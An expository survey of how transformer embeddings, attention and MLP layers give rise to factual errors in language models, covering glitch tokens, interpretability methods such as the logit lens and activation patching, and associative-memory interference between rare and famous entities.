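# Embeddings and transformer attention as sources of factual errors in large language models

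## How a transformer turns a question into an answer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, a program picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Some continuations are fluent and give the right kind of answer, but are false. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, describes Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as Meng, Bau and colleagues noted in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Millikan was a physicist, so the model gave a scientific profession, but one in a neighbouring field. Much of the literature calls such cases "hallucinations", but that word also covers text that contradicts the prompt. The narrower term "factual error" means a statement by the model that is false about the world.

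The wording of the answer does not reveal where the error arose. The vectors that represent "Millikan" may have been poor, a layer that supplies stored facts may have supplied the wrong profession, or the network may have had the right profession and lost it before the output. Telling these possibilities apart requires following a prompt through the network. This section follows "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" through a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models, in which each position in the text can draw on earlier positions but not later ones.

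### Tokens, vectors and layers

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units in a fixed vocabulary. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. The tokenizer for Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Eiffel" into "E", "iff" and "el". Tokenizers differ between models. The one for the larger Llama 3.1 70B splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for inspecting such models.

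A lookup table then replaces each token with a learned vector, its input embedding. In the largest GPT-2, the table has 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers each. The token "el" gets the same row wherever it occurs.

From here on each position carries a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds two updates. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next, leaving out normalisation, as

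xᵢ(new) = xᵢ(old) + aᵢ + mᵢ

where i is the position, aᵢ the output of the attention part of the layer and mᵢ the output of its MLP part (a multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network).

Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working side by side. Each head multiplies the vector at a position by three learned matrices to obtain a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position i gives to an earlier position j depends on how well the query at i matches the key at j:

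αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d), with j ≤ i and the sum over all m ≤ i

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then adds up the values, weighted by α, and a fourth matrix W_O maps the sum back to the size of the residual stream:

output of the head at i = (Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ) W_O

Queries and keys determine which positions a head takes information from, and values and W_O determine what information it passes on. A head at the final "of" can therefore put nearly all its attention weight on "Tower" and still pass on the wrong information.

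The MLP layer works on one position at a time, computing m = W₂ σ(W₁(x + a)). Each row of W₁ acts as a pattern, the function σ suppresses weak matches, and each strong match adds the corresponding column of W₂ to the stream. This is why MLP layers are often described as key-value memories. Given a pattern such as the representation of a landmark, the layer outputs a vector that favours related words.

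After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with the output embedding of each token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives that token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings, while other models train a separate output matrix. To produce a longer answer, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again.

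### Assembling a name from its pieces

None of the tokens "E", "iff" or "el" indicates Paris by itself. Since a position cannot draw on later ones, the model can combine the whole name only at its last token, "Tower". Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, using the Space Needle as an example. Until the model reaches "Needle", "Space" could equally begin "Space Jam" or "Space Station".

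Their experiment used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to identify the token at a hidden state's position or just before it. They tested the probes on 5,063 factual prompts that Llama 2 7B completes correctly. Accuracy fell steeply within the early layers, but only at the last token of a subject's name. For example, both "Star" and "Wars" become hard to recover from the hidden state at "Wars". Feucht and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens with a representation of the whole name. This is plausible, but a failing linear probe shows only that the information is no longer in a form the probe can use. They also tested only known entities and models of the Llama family.

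Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tried to recover whole words from the model's internal states. They took the state at the last piece of a split word and inserted it, as a single vector, into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B produced the full word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state produced the full word. Either the model never builds a unified representation of those words or the method fails to detect it.

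The best causal evidence so far comes from *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026), which artificially split English words that exist as one token and measured how closely the state at the last piece resembled the state of the intact word. The study paired splits that the model reassembles well with splits that it reassembles badly. In Llama 2 7B, when the two words differed in their first piece, transplanting the attention output of a single early layer closed 53% of the gap between them. When they differed in the last piece, the same transplant closed only 1%, while transplanting the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore passes on a signal from the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the signal from the last piece. Attention and the MLP had the same roles in twelve models, within the first 6 to 30% of their layers.

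A model can fail to assemble tokens into the right word. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model's likely next words include "technology", but when it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word. This kind of error occurs before the model retrieves any fact. How often it happens with proper names is less clear, because Busigin and Pinter had to leave out words that the tokenizer always splits.

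Writers use the word "embedding" both for the rows of the fixed table and for the states that later layers compute from them. Geva and colleagues projected both onto the vocabulary, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share was 19.3% on average in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, for the best single input embedding in a subject's name. Averaging the embeddings of the whole name gave 4.1% and 11.5%. The state at the last token of the name, some way up the network, reached nearly 50%. The table therefore holds some factual associations, and the layers add most of the rest. A bad row in the table affects every text that contains the token, while a bad state in a middle layer affects only the prompt being processed.

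### Recall in three steps

The most influential account of how "Paris" gets from the model's weights to the final position comes from the same work by Geva and colleagues. For GPT-2 and GPT-J, they examined about 1,200 prompts each that the model answered correctly. One was "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

The first step is subject enrichment. At the last token of the name, early and middle layers add attributes of the entity, whether or not they are needed to answer the prompt. In GPT-J, the state for Joe Montana gives high scores to "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". The MLP layers add most of these attributes. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero reduced the share of related tokens by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

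Next, information about the relation ("is in the city of") reaches the final position. The evidence comes from attention knockout, a technique that blocks the final position from attending to chosen positions over a band of layers. Blocking the words outside the subject's name reduced the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers than the effect of blocking the subject.

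In the last step, attribute extraction, attention heads in the middle-to-upper layers draw the requested attribute from the enriched subject to the final position. Blocking access to the subject in those layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the update from at least one attention layer ranked the eventual answer first among all tokens, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The heads do more than copy, because the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state. They also store some of the associations themselves. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2, a head's own weights linked the subject to the attribute.

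Meng and colleagues had already pointed to the last token of the subject using a different method, causal tracing. They ran a prompt normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's input embeddings so that the correct answer became unlikely. They then repeated the noisy run while restoring one internal state to its clean value. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last subject token recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP output there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

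Describing recall as a series of steps suggests where it might fail, and *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) traces errors both to insufficient enrichment and to ineffective extraction. But later work on newer models has complicated each step, so the description needs some qualification.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the earlier experiments on 17 models. GPT and Llama models showed the same pattern as before. In models built on Alibaba's Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributed more than the MLPs did.

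Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject's name before the model can answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the subject's representation needed no further processing after layer 4.6 on average, which fits the idea of early enrichment. But a typical fact needed several layers, and for about 80% of the facts a second, deeper set of layers could do the same job. In 44.5% of the Llama cases, the model needed the subject's states from earlier layers as well as its finished state. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading".

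Facts that change over time add another complication. In four open-weight models, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) finds that information about a year given in the prompt takes two parallel routes, one through the subject's representation and the other straight to the final position. The three steps remain a good first approximation of how models process short factual prompts, but they do not show where a particular fact is stored.

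### Reading a state and replacing it

Two methods supply much of the evidence about what happens between input and output. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the first, the logit lens, in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It takes the state at some intermediate layer and applies the output embeddings to it as though the network ended there:

logits at layer ℓ = W_U x(ℓ)

where W_U is the matrix of output embeddings. In GPT-2 the readings typically run from nonsense through shallow guesses to good ones. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an intermediate layer favours "oreceptor" and a later one the correct "oregressive". The trick works at all because each layer adds to the stream instead of rewriting it, so that states tend to stay in a format the output embeddings can interpret.

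A middle layer may encode a fact in directions that do not line up with the output embeddings, and the logit lens then returns noise. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that the logit lens had a decoding accuracy of only 0.05 to 0.08 in middle layers. The tuned lens, which first passes the state through a learned linear map, reached 0.30 to 0.36. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also finds the logit lens's top predictions hard to trust in early layers. A layer may therefore encode an answer that is missing from the readout. A token can also rank first at one layer and have no influence on the answer, because the lens is "fundamentally correlational rather than causal" (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

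Activation patching directly tests whether an internal state influences a model's output. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter records the internal states from the Eiffel Tower run, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with the state at one layer and position replaced by the corresponding recorded state. If the output changes to "Paris", the replacement state was enough, in that setting, to produce the answer.

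Their demonstration also shows that the two methods can give different results. When the logit lens is applied to the state at "Tower" in layer 20, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third. Yet when that state is transplanted into the Colosseum prompt, the model answers "Paris". Later layers evidently extract information from the state that its top-ranked token does not show.

Patching also has limitations. If a transplant changes nothing, the information may be elsewhere, or a backup route may have compensated for the change. A successful transplant shows what a state can do under intervention, but the model may not rely on that state in an ordinary run. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether the model ordinarily relies on the alternative routes they found. Results also depend on the details of the procedure. When Hochman and colleagues stopped feeding states from a different subject into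 the layers they meant to bypass, the alternative routes in Llama ended on average at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9. In the Qwen-based models that Choe and colleagues studied, restoring early attention had a large effect, while severing it had little. These two versions of the same idea gave conflicting results, and a third, more drastic intervention supported the first.

### From logits to an answer

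Suppose, using invented numbers, that the vocabulary has only three tokens and the Eiffel Tower prompt ends with a logit of 5.0 for "Paris", 4.2 for "Rome" and 1.0 for "blue". Softmax raises e to the power of each logit, which gives 148.4, 66.7 and 2.7, then divides each result by their total, 217.8, to get probabilities of about 0.68, 0.31 and 0.01. A program that always takes the likeliest token prints "Paris". One that draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities prints "Rome" nearly one time in three and "blue" about one time in eighty.

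The most likely error is thus a wrong answer of the right type. The words "is in the city of" raise the logits of all cities, so "Paris" and "Rome" both start far ahead of "blue", and only what the model has retrieved about the subject separates them. A small disturbance can reverse their order. Adding 1.0 to the logit of "Rome" gives it a probability of 0.55 against 0.45 for "Paris", whereas "blue" would need more than 4 extra points to overtake "Paris". The outcome depends on the correct token's lead over its strongest competitor, which *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) calls the selection margin.

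Enriched states already contain such competitors. When Geva and colleagues read out GPT-2's state for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the highly ranked words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in *Time Course MechInterp*, which followed the open model OLMo-7B through 40 stages of training. For questions whose answer is a person, such as the director of a film, the correct name was often among the model's ten most likely candidates even when it did not yet rank first. They conclude that the remaining difficulty was ranking the candidates. They tested only 47 such facts and scored only the first token of each name.

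No step in the computation checks a candidate against the world. Softmax does not preserve the overall strength of the evidence, because it depends only on differences between logits. Subtracting 4 from all three numbers above leaves the probabilities unchanged, so "Paris" can receive the same high probability whether support for every city is weak or strong. A reply such as "I don't know" gets no special treatment and is selected by its logits like any other text. Basic training does not add a separate test of truth either. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the training task as predicting the next token, with the model learning whatever distinctions reduce its prediction errors. Those can include a great many facts, since facts help to predict text. Where the model has not learned a fact, or does not retrieve it, the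 same procedure still returns a best-scoring continuation, which can be plausible but false, like "astronomer" for Millikan.

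## Glitch tokens: words whose input vectors were hardly trained

An error can begin in the lookup table, before any layer of the network runs. If a token's row holds almost no information about the token, every later step depends on a poor input. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which, with its leading space, is a single token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. In early 2023, when users asked ChatGPT to repeat the string, it returned "distribute".

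In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe finding the token by accident. They were clustering the input embeddings of GPT models and looking up the token nearest each cluster's centre. The same odd strings kept turning up, including " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", and many of them had embeddings close to the average of all the rows in the table. Web searches did not explain the strings, so they asked ChatGPT.

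They then asked a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions to repeat each token in the vocabulary. After a second round with ChatGPT, 374 problem tokens remained. About 241 were fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT turned into "physics". The other 133 or so had stranger effects. ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", while GPT-3 answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk" and gave evasive replies to other tokens, such as "I can't hear you." Some replies changed from run to run, even at a setting that should always pick the most likely token. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations had almost equal logits, so rounding errors affected which one was picked.

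SolidGoldMagikarp is a Reddit username. Commenters on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced it to r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards one comment at a time. The most active members had each posted tens or hundreds of thousands of numbers. The commenters suggested that these members' names were frequent in the text used to build the vocabulary, and that a later filter removed most of the same pages from the text used to train the model. Rumbelow and Watkins offer a similar mismatch as a "possible, partial explanation" for the other strings, many of which look like leftover text from online shops and game logs. Both explanations were inferences from the strings.

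### How a row stays untrained

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Because it chooses pairs only by frequency, a name that one website repeats often enough can become a token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) reports that a single document about the maximum length of Java variable names produced several long tokens in the tokenizer of the code model StarCoder2. Byte-pair encoding also keeps the shorter tokens that it merges into longer ones. For example, " TheNitrome" remains in GPT-2's vocabulary although the tokenizer nearly always merges it into " TheNitromeFan".

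The developers then fix the vocabulary and train the network, often on different text. In simplified form, and for a model with separate input and output matrices, one training step changes the input row e of a token as follows:

e(new) = (1 − ηλ) e(old) − η g

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay (a routine pull of the weights towards zero), and g is the gradient, which points in the direction that would increase the prediction error. An input row affects the error only where its token occurs, so when a batch of text doesn't contain the token, g is zero and only weight decay changes the row. If ηλ were 0.00003, the row would shrink to about 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps without the token. Without weight decay, it would keep its random starting value. In both cases, the row contains no information about how to spell the token or which words go with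 it.

Training updates output embeddings differently because every token's logit enters the softmax at every step. When a token is not the correct next token, training pushes its output vector slightly away from the current hidden state. Tokens that are never correct all receive similar pushes, so their vectors come to point in a similar direction and their logits become very low. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so these pushes also mostly determine the input vectors of such tokens. This may explain why the tokens cluster together and why the model has trouble producing them.

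### Finding the tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo used this account to detect glitch tokens. For models with separate input and output matrices, they ranked tokens by the length of their input rows, shortest first. For models with a shared matrix, they averaged the rows of tokens known to be unused and ranked the other tokens by how closely their rows pointed in the direction of that average. They then tested the top 2% with repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt.

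OLMo v1.7 7B's developers supplied counts of how often each token occurred in training, which allowed a direct check of the indicators. The indicators correlated strongly with these counts, from absent tokens to very common ones. Land and Bartolo also prompted the model with nearly its whole vocabulary, and 191 tokens failed. Testing only the top 2% had already found 175 of them.

Llama 2 7B had 20 confirmed tokens, GPT-2 XL had 67, Llama 3 8B had 556, and Google's Gemma 2B, whose vocabulary has 256,000 entries, had 3,161. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. The best evidence for the mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's comes from models that share a tokenizer. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same collection of text as its tokenizer and had only 10 confirmed tokens, while OLMo reused that tokenizer with other data and had more than 170.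 These models differ in other ways too, but models that use GPT-2's tokenizer show the same pattern. GPT-J, which was developed separately from GPT-2, had 200 confirmed tokens, three times as many as GPT-2 XL. The most famous glitch token, " SolidGoldMagikarp", was confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

### Tokens with a little training

Later work found glitch tokens that had evidently received some training. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, a blog post of January 2025, examined DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight Chinese model, and R1, the reasoning model built on it. The author set aside nearly half of the 128,000 tokens, mainly Chinese text and broken characters, and asked V3 to repeat each of the other 70,698 in two runs. Many of the failures were words in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. The model tended to replace one of them, "kasarangang" ("moderate"), with other words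 beginning with K, but also with "°C" and "temperature". The author's explanation is that Cebuano Wikipedia often uses the word to describe temperatures.

*GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) gives a supporting example from a later version of DeepSeek-V3. When asked to spell "ispiele", the model produced "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". The token looks like the end of "Beispiele", the German word for "examples". If that is its origin, its vector carried some of the word's meaning but not its letters. A few appearances in training may thus teach a model a token's topic but not which word it is. Because the wrong answer is on the right topic, a reader is less likely to notice the mistake than when a username turns into "distribute".

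Short or oddly placed rows may not reveal every such token. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches by behaviour. It looks for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next, as measured by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when the probability is spread over many candidates. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try next. Across ten models from five families, it was more accurate than earlier methods and needed fewer queries. High entropy fits Rumbelow and Watkins's guess about nearly equal logits. However, the search could miss a token that the model misreads with confidence.

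Estimates of how common glitch tokens are depend heavily on the test. Fan and colleagues counted any token that a model failed to repeat on request. By that standard, the chat version of Llama 2 7B had 4,743, or 15% of the tokens they tried, compared with the 20 that Land and Bartolo confirmed in the base model. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, also required the model to spell each token and count its characters, and 17% of the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B failed at least one of the three tasks. Language models often miscount the letters of familiar words, so totals from broader tests like this one probably include many tokens whose input vectors were adequately trained.

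Newer models can have fewer glitch tokens under the same definition. Fan and colleagues found 2,539 in the first version of Mistral's 7B chat model and 1,020 in the third, and they attribute the decrease to larger and broader training data. However, Tang and colleagues cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

### Repairing the network or replacing the token

Fan and colleagues also compared Mistral 7B's internal activations for glitch tokens with those for normal tokens. The difference grew towards the later layers and was larger in the MLP layers than in attention. They then added to the later MLP layers small trainable branches that switch on only when the prompt contains a known glitch token. Across five models, this repaired an average of 86.88% of the tokens that had failed the repetition test. The training examples used the same tokens as the test, so the result shows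 that later layers can learn the right reply to a known bad vector, but not that the fault began in those layers.

Without changing the model's weights, Tang and colleagues searched for a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string as each glitch token, and substituted it before the model ran. Across ten models, this fixed 85.10% of the glitch tokens without causing new failures among the normal ones. Deleting the tokenizer rule that creates a glitch token worked much less well. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fixed 37% of the glitch tokens but broke nearly 10% of the normal ones, because longer words often depend on the same rule. In a Qwen model, for example, removing "rastructure" also broke up "Infrastructure".

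One of their examples goes beyond repetition and spelling to a factual error, a fluent but false statement about the world. When a question contained "fortawesome" as a single glitch token, the model described a game about building forts. With a space in the middle, "fort awesome", it correctly described an icon library. Replacing the token with normal pieces, without changing the visible text, restored the relevant answer. The model had the information about the icon library, but the vector for "fortawesome" did not lead to it.

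### Well-trained tokens in unfamiliar pairs

Tokenization can cause errors even when a token's input row appears well trained. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) produced such failures with tokens that contain only part of a character. These tokens exist because characters outside the basic Latin alphabet usually take two or more bytes, and byte-pair encoding can merge bytes across character boundaries. For instance, the Devanagari letter "ट" has three bytes. In the phrase "ट能", one token holds the first two, and the next holds the third together with all of "能".

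When Jang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 what this phrase meant, the model treated it as one garbled symbol. When they split the same phrase between the two characters, the model identified "ट" as a Devanagari consonant, which it could not do from the original pair of tokens.

For the main experiment, they ranked the tokens in each model's vocabulary by estimated training, using indicators like those of Land and Bartolo, and discarded the less trained half. They combined incomplete tokens from the other half into up to 100 two-token phrases per model. Each phrase mixed two writing systems, so it was unlikely to have occurred in training. For comparison, they also made two-token phrases from complete tokens with similar training scores. A phrase counted as a failure only if the model could not reproduce it in any of four prompts. The failure rates were as follows.

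| Model | Pairs of complete tokens | Pairs of incomplete tokens | Same incomplete phrases, split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 48% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 20% | 77% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 33% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% | 73% | 1% |
| Command-R | 8% | 49% | 55% |

In Llama 3.1, splitting the phrases into different tokens removed about 90% of the failures, although the weights and the visible text stayed the same. If the model had failed because it knew nothing about these phrases, the new split would not have helped, and repeating a phrase requires no knowledge of the world. The new split helped even though it gave the model more tokens to reproduce, in a sequence that its tokenizer would never generate.

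Poorly trained individual rows are also an unlikely cause, since complete tokens with similar scores rarely failed in most of the models. Jang and colleagues suggest that an incomplete token depends so heavily on its neighbours that the model cannot interpret it next to an unfamiliar one. If so, the fault would lie in the early layers that combine pieces into words, not in the lookup table.

Command-R was an exception, with slightly more failures under the new split. The mix of Hebrew and Korean in most of its phrases does not seem to be the reason, because the new split reduced Llama 3.1's failures on 38 Hebrew and Korean phrases from 32 to 20. The experiment measured repetition, not factual accuracy. Jang and colleagues sometimes saw models confidently explain terms that probably do not exist, but they could not score such explanations systematically across so many languages.

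### How much this explains

Severely undertrained tokens are rare in ordinary questions. Their input vectors stay undertrained because the tokens hardly ever occur in the training text, and most questions resemble that text. The risk is greater where unusual strings are common, as in code, database fields and usernames, or in languages with little text online. Even there, the average effect can be modest. When Tang and colleagues replaced the glitch tokens in natural texts that contained them, the models' prediction loss per byte fell by 8.4%.

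There is unusually direct evidence that glitch-token errors start in the embedding table. Researchers can identify a suspect token from the weights before anyone writes a prompt, and replacing that token usually corrects the output without changing the rest of the network. Few everyday factual errors can be found and corrected this way. The pieces of a rare name such as "Eiffel" also occur in many other words, so each piece has had plenty of training. If a model can repeat "Robert Millikan" but describes him as an astronomer, the error probably arises after the embedding table.

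## A rare name replaced by a famous one

A model can receive every token of a description intact and still name someone better known than the person described. Elon Ganor is an Israeli entrepreneur and artist who ran VocalTec, which made the first commercial software for internet voice calls. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a general description of Ganor as a photo artist and technology entrepreneur who had founded several companies. The model assigned a far higher probability to "Elon Musk" than to "Elon Ganor".

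People often attribute such errors to the two names having similar embeddings. Musk also appears in far more text than Ganor, and the two share a first name and a line of work. Each of these factors could produce the same wrong answer through a different mechanism.

### Following the drift from layer to layer

Bhatia and colleagues extend the logit lens. At each layer, they apply it to the state at the position where the answer will appear and keep the highest-scoring words as a small map of concepts. To look for causal links between the concepts, they find the prompt token that most supports each concept, replace that token with an unrelated one, and measure how far the probabilities of the other concepts fall. In the last layer's map for the Ganor prompt, phrases such as "technology entrepreneur" were linked to "Musk".

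They show the change across layers most fully for an ambiguous word. When a prompt used "bank" in the sense of a river bank, the map for Qwen3-0.6B at layer 15 still contained "river" and "water". By layers 23 and 27 "money" and "finance" dominated it, and the model answered as though the prompt concerned a financial bank. To measure the shift, Bhatia and colleagues divide the concepts into those that fit the context and those that belong to the competing reading, and compute a contextual alignment score:

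score at layer ℓ = Σ |cos(x(ℓ), u_v)| over fitting concepts ÷ Σ |cos(x(ℓ), u_v)| over all concepts

Here x(ℓ) is the state and u_v is the output embedding of concept v. A score near 1 means the state lines up almost entirely with concepts that fit. Three layers are marked: the one where the score begins a lasting decline, the one where it drops below 0.8, and the one after which it stays low.

Across 750 prompts for each of four small models, with 135 million to about 1 billion parameters, the score at the final layer had a correlation of −0.863 with the error rate. This strong correlation is partly expected, because a last-layer state that favours the wrong concepts will usually produce the wrong answer. A similar correlation at a middle layer would be better evidence that the drift comes before the error.

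Most of the prompts depended on a contextual cue rather than a name, for instance whether a trunk seen in a forest is a car part. Ganor is a single example. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the answer "Musk" to training passages that pair similar descriptions with him, but they did not count such passages.

### How a strong memory can outscore an exact match

A very simple model of memory shows how a famous entity could take over. Suppose that the network looks up each entity i with a key vector kᵢ, and that it has stored an attribute vector vᵢ for that entity with strength fᵢ. A linear associative memory adds all these pairs together in one matrix:

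W = Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

Multiplying the matrix by the key of the entity in question, k_q, gives

W k_q = Σᵢ fᵢ (kᵢ · k_q) vᵢ

The result contains every stored attribute, each weighted by its strength and by the similarity between its key and the key in the question.

Take a rare entity with strength 1 and a famous one with strength 5. Their keys have length 1 and a similarity of 0.3. Their attributes are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are perpendicular, so neither adds to the other's score. For a question about the rare entity, the scores are

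right attribute: 1 × 1 = 1

wrong attribute: 5 × 0.3 = 1.5

The wrong attribute scores higher even though the key matches the rare entity exactly. If these scores were the logits of the only two candidates, the wrong one would have a probability of 0.62. A question about the famous entity gives a score of 5 for its own attribute and only 0.3 for the rare entity's, so the error occurs only for questions about the rare entity. It occurs when the similarity of the keys exceeds the ratio of the rare entity's strength to the famous one's, which is 1/5 here.

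The keys for two names may be similar because the names share a word. If the keys for "Elon Ganor" and "Elon Musk" were each the scaled sum of their two word vectors, and the vectors for all three words were equally long and perpendicular to each other, the keys would have a similarity of 0.5. The wrong attribute would then score 2.5. A network can reduce this overlap by building a state for the whole name that differs from the sum of its parts, as the early layers do when they assemble words.

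Entities that aren't famous can also cause this error if several of them share an attribute. Four entities of strength 1, each with a similarity of 0.3 to the rare entity, together give their shared attribute a score of 1.2, which is higher than the correct attribute's score.

Real transformers spread facts over many layers and heads, and the nonlinear function in an MLP can suppress weak matches. Once the model predicts a fact well, each further mention also adds less to the strength f, because training changes the weights less. Most importantly, two keys with a similarity of 0.3 still point in different directions, so a better W would return both attributes without error. Interference in this kind of memory occurs either because training did not find such a matrix or because there are too many facts for one to exist.

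### More facts than dimensions

The residual stream of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 dimensions, so at most 1,600 keys can be perpendicular to one another. A model that represents more features than it has dimensions must use directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) estimates the resulting noise-to-signal ratio as roughly N/d for N stored pairs and d-dimensional keys. Reading a stored vector accurately would therefore require N to be no larger than about d.

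A language model's task is easier because the right token only has to outscore the others. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that a d × d matrix can then store about d² facts, up to logarithmic factors. The construction is the sum above with equal strengths and random keys, and it assumes that each entity has a different answer. The capacity of a linear memory can fall to about d when many entities share an answer, as is common for real attributes such as profession and country.

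Training may also find better matrices than the plain sum. According to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026), the earlier proof guarantees that the plain sum works when d² is much larger than n(log n)⁴, where n is the number of facts. When Nichani and colleagues trained such memories, the required d² grew only in proportion to n log n. The plain sum might also work with a smaller d² than the proof requires, so the comparison is only suggestive.

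Crowding alone is a poor explanation for the answer "Musk". Two random unit vectors in 1,600 dimensions typically have a similarity with a magnitude of about 1/√1600, or 0.025. At that level, a single famous entity would have to be 40 times as strong as a rare one to replace it, and the famous entity could come from any field. A similarity of 0.3 would more plausibly come from learned structure, since similar states for two entrepreneurs help a network predict similar text about them.

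Nichani and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can store all its facts in either the attention heads' value matrices or the MLP. They also analyse training in a simplified model with a single linear attention head. At one stage, this model answers from the relation alone, for example by naming any capital when asked for a particular country's capital. Only later does it learn to use the subject. A large model might remain close to the earlier stage for rarely mentioned people, but the proof does not cover large models.

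### Fragments of a prompt as triggers

So far each key has stood for a whole entity. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) let any subsequence of the prompt's tokens act as a key. A subsequence keeps the tokens in their original order, but they need not be adjacent.

One example describes a successful singer, born in New York, whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but OLMo-7B also suggested singers born elsewhere. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" a more likely answer. John composed songs for the film, so mentioning its title favoured his name even though the sentence denied a connection.

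Sun and colleagues define the association between an input subsequence s and an output o as

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o in the output, given s in the input) ÷ P(o in the output)]

A positive value means the fragment makes the output more likely. If the fragments act independently, the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its associations with the fragments in the prompt, plus a term for how common the answer is overall. "Born in New York" may favour Crespo, but it has to outweigh everything else in the prompt that favours John.

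They also show that a transformer's final logits can take the form of such a weighted sum, with nearly perpendicular vectors for different fragments. A model can therefore give the wrong answer because two entities share cues, even when the vectors for individual cues are well separated. This differs from interference in which the two entities' keys happen to lie close together. Shared cues also produced the 0.5 similarity between the imagined keys for Ganor and Musk.

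To find the fragment of a prompt that triggers an error, Sun and colleagues made 512 variants of the prompt by randomly replacing tokens with close neighbours from the embedding table. They then built the trigger one token at a time, keeping the 20 best candidates at each step. In the main test, they surrounded a trigger half as long as the prompt with random tokens or with text from other models, and counted how often the same error returned.

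In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the triggers reproduced the error in an average of 46.5% of cases across seven kinds of task. The best of the standard methods for finding influential tokens reached 19.8%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%. The comparison favours the new method, because its search optimises almost the same quantity that the test measures. Rates were lower for biographies, the task closest to the Ganor case, at 29% for Llama and 17.3% for OLMo.

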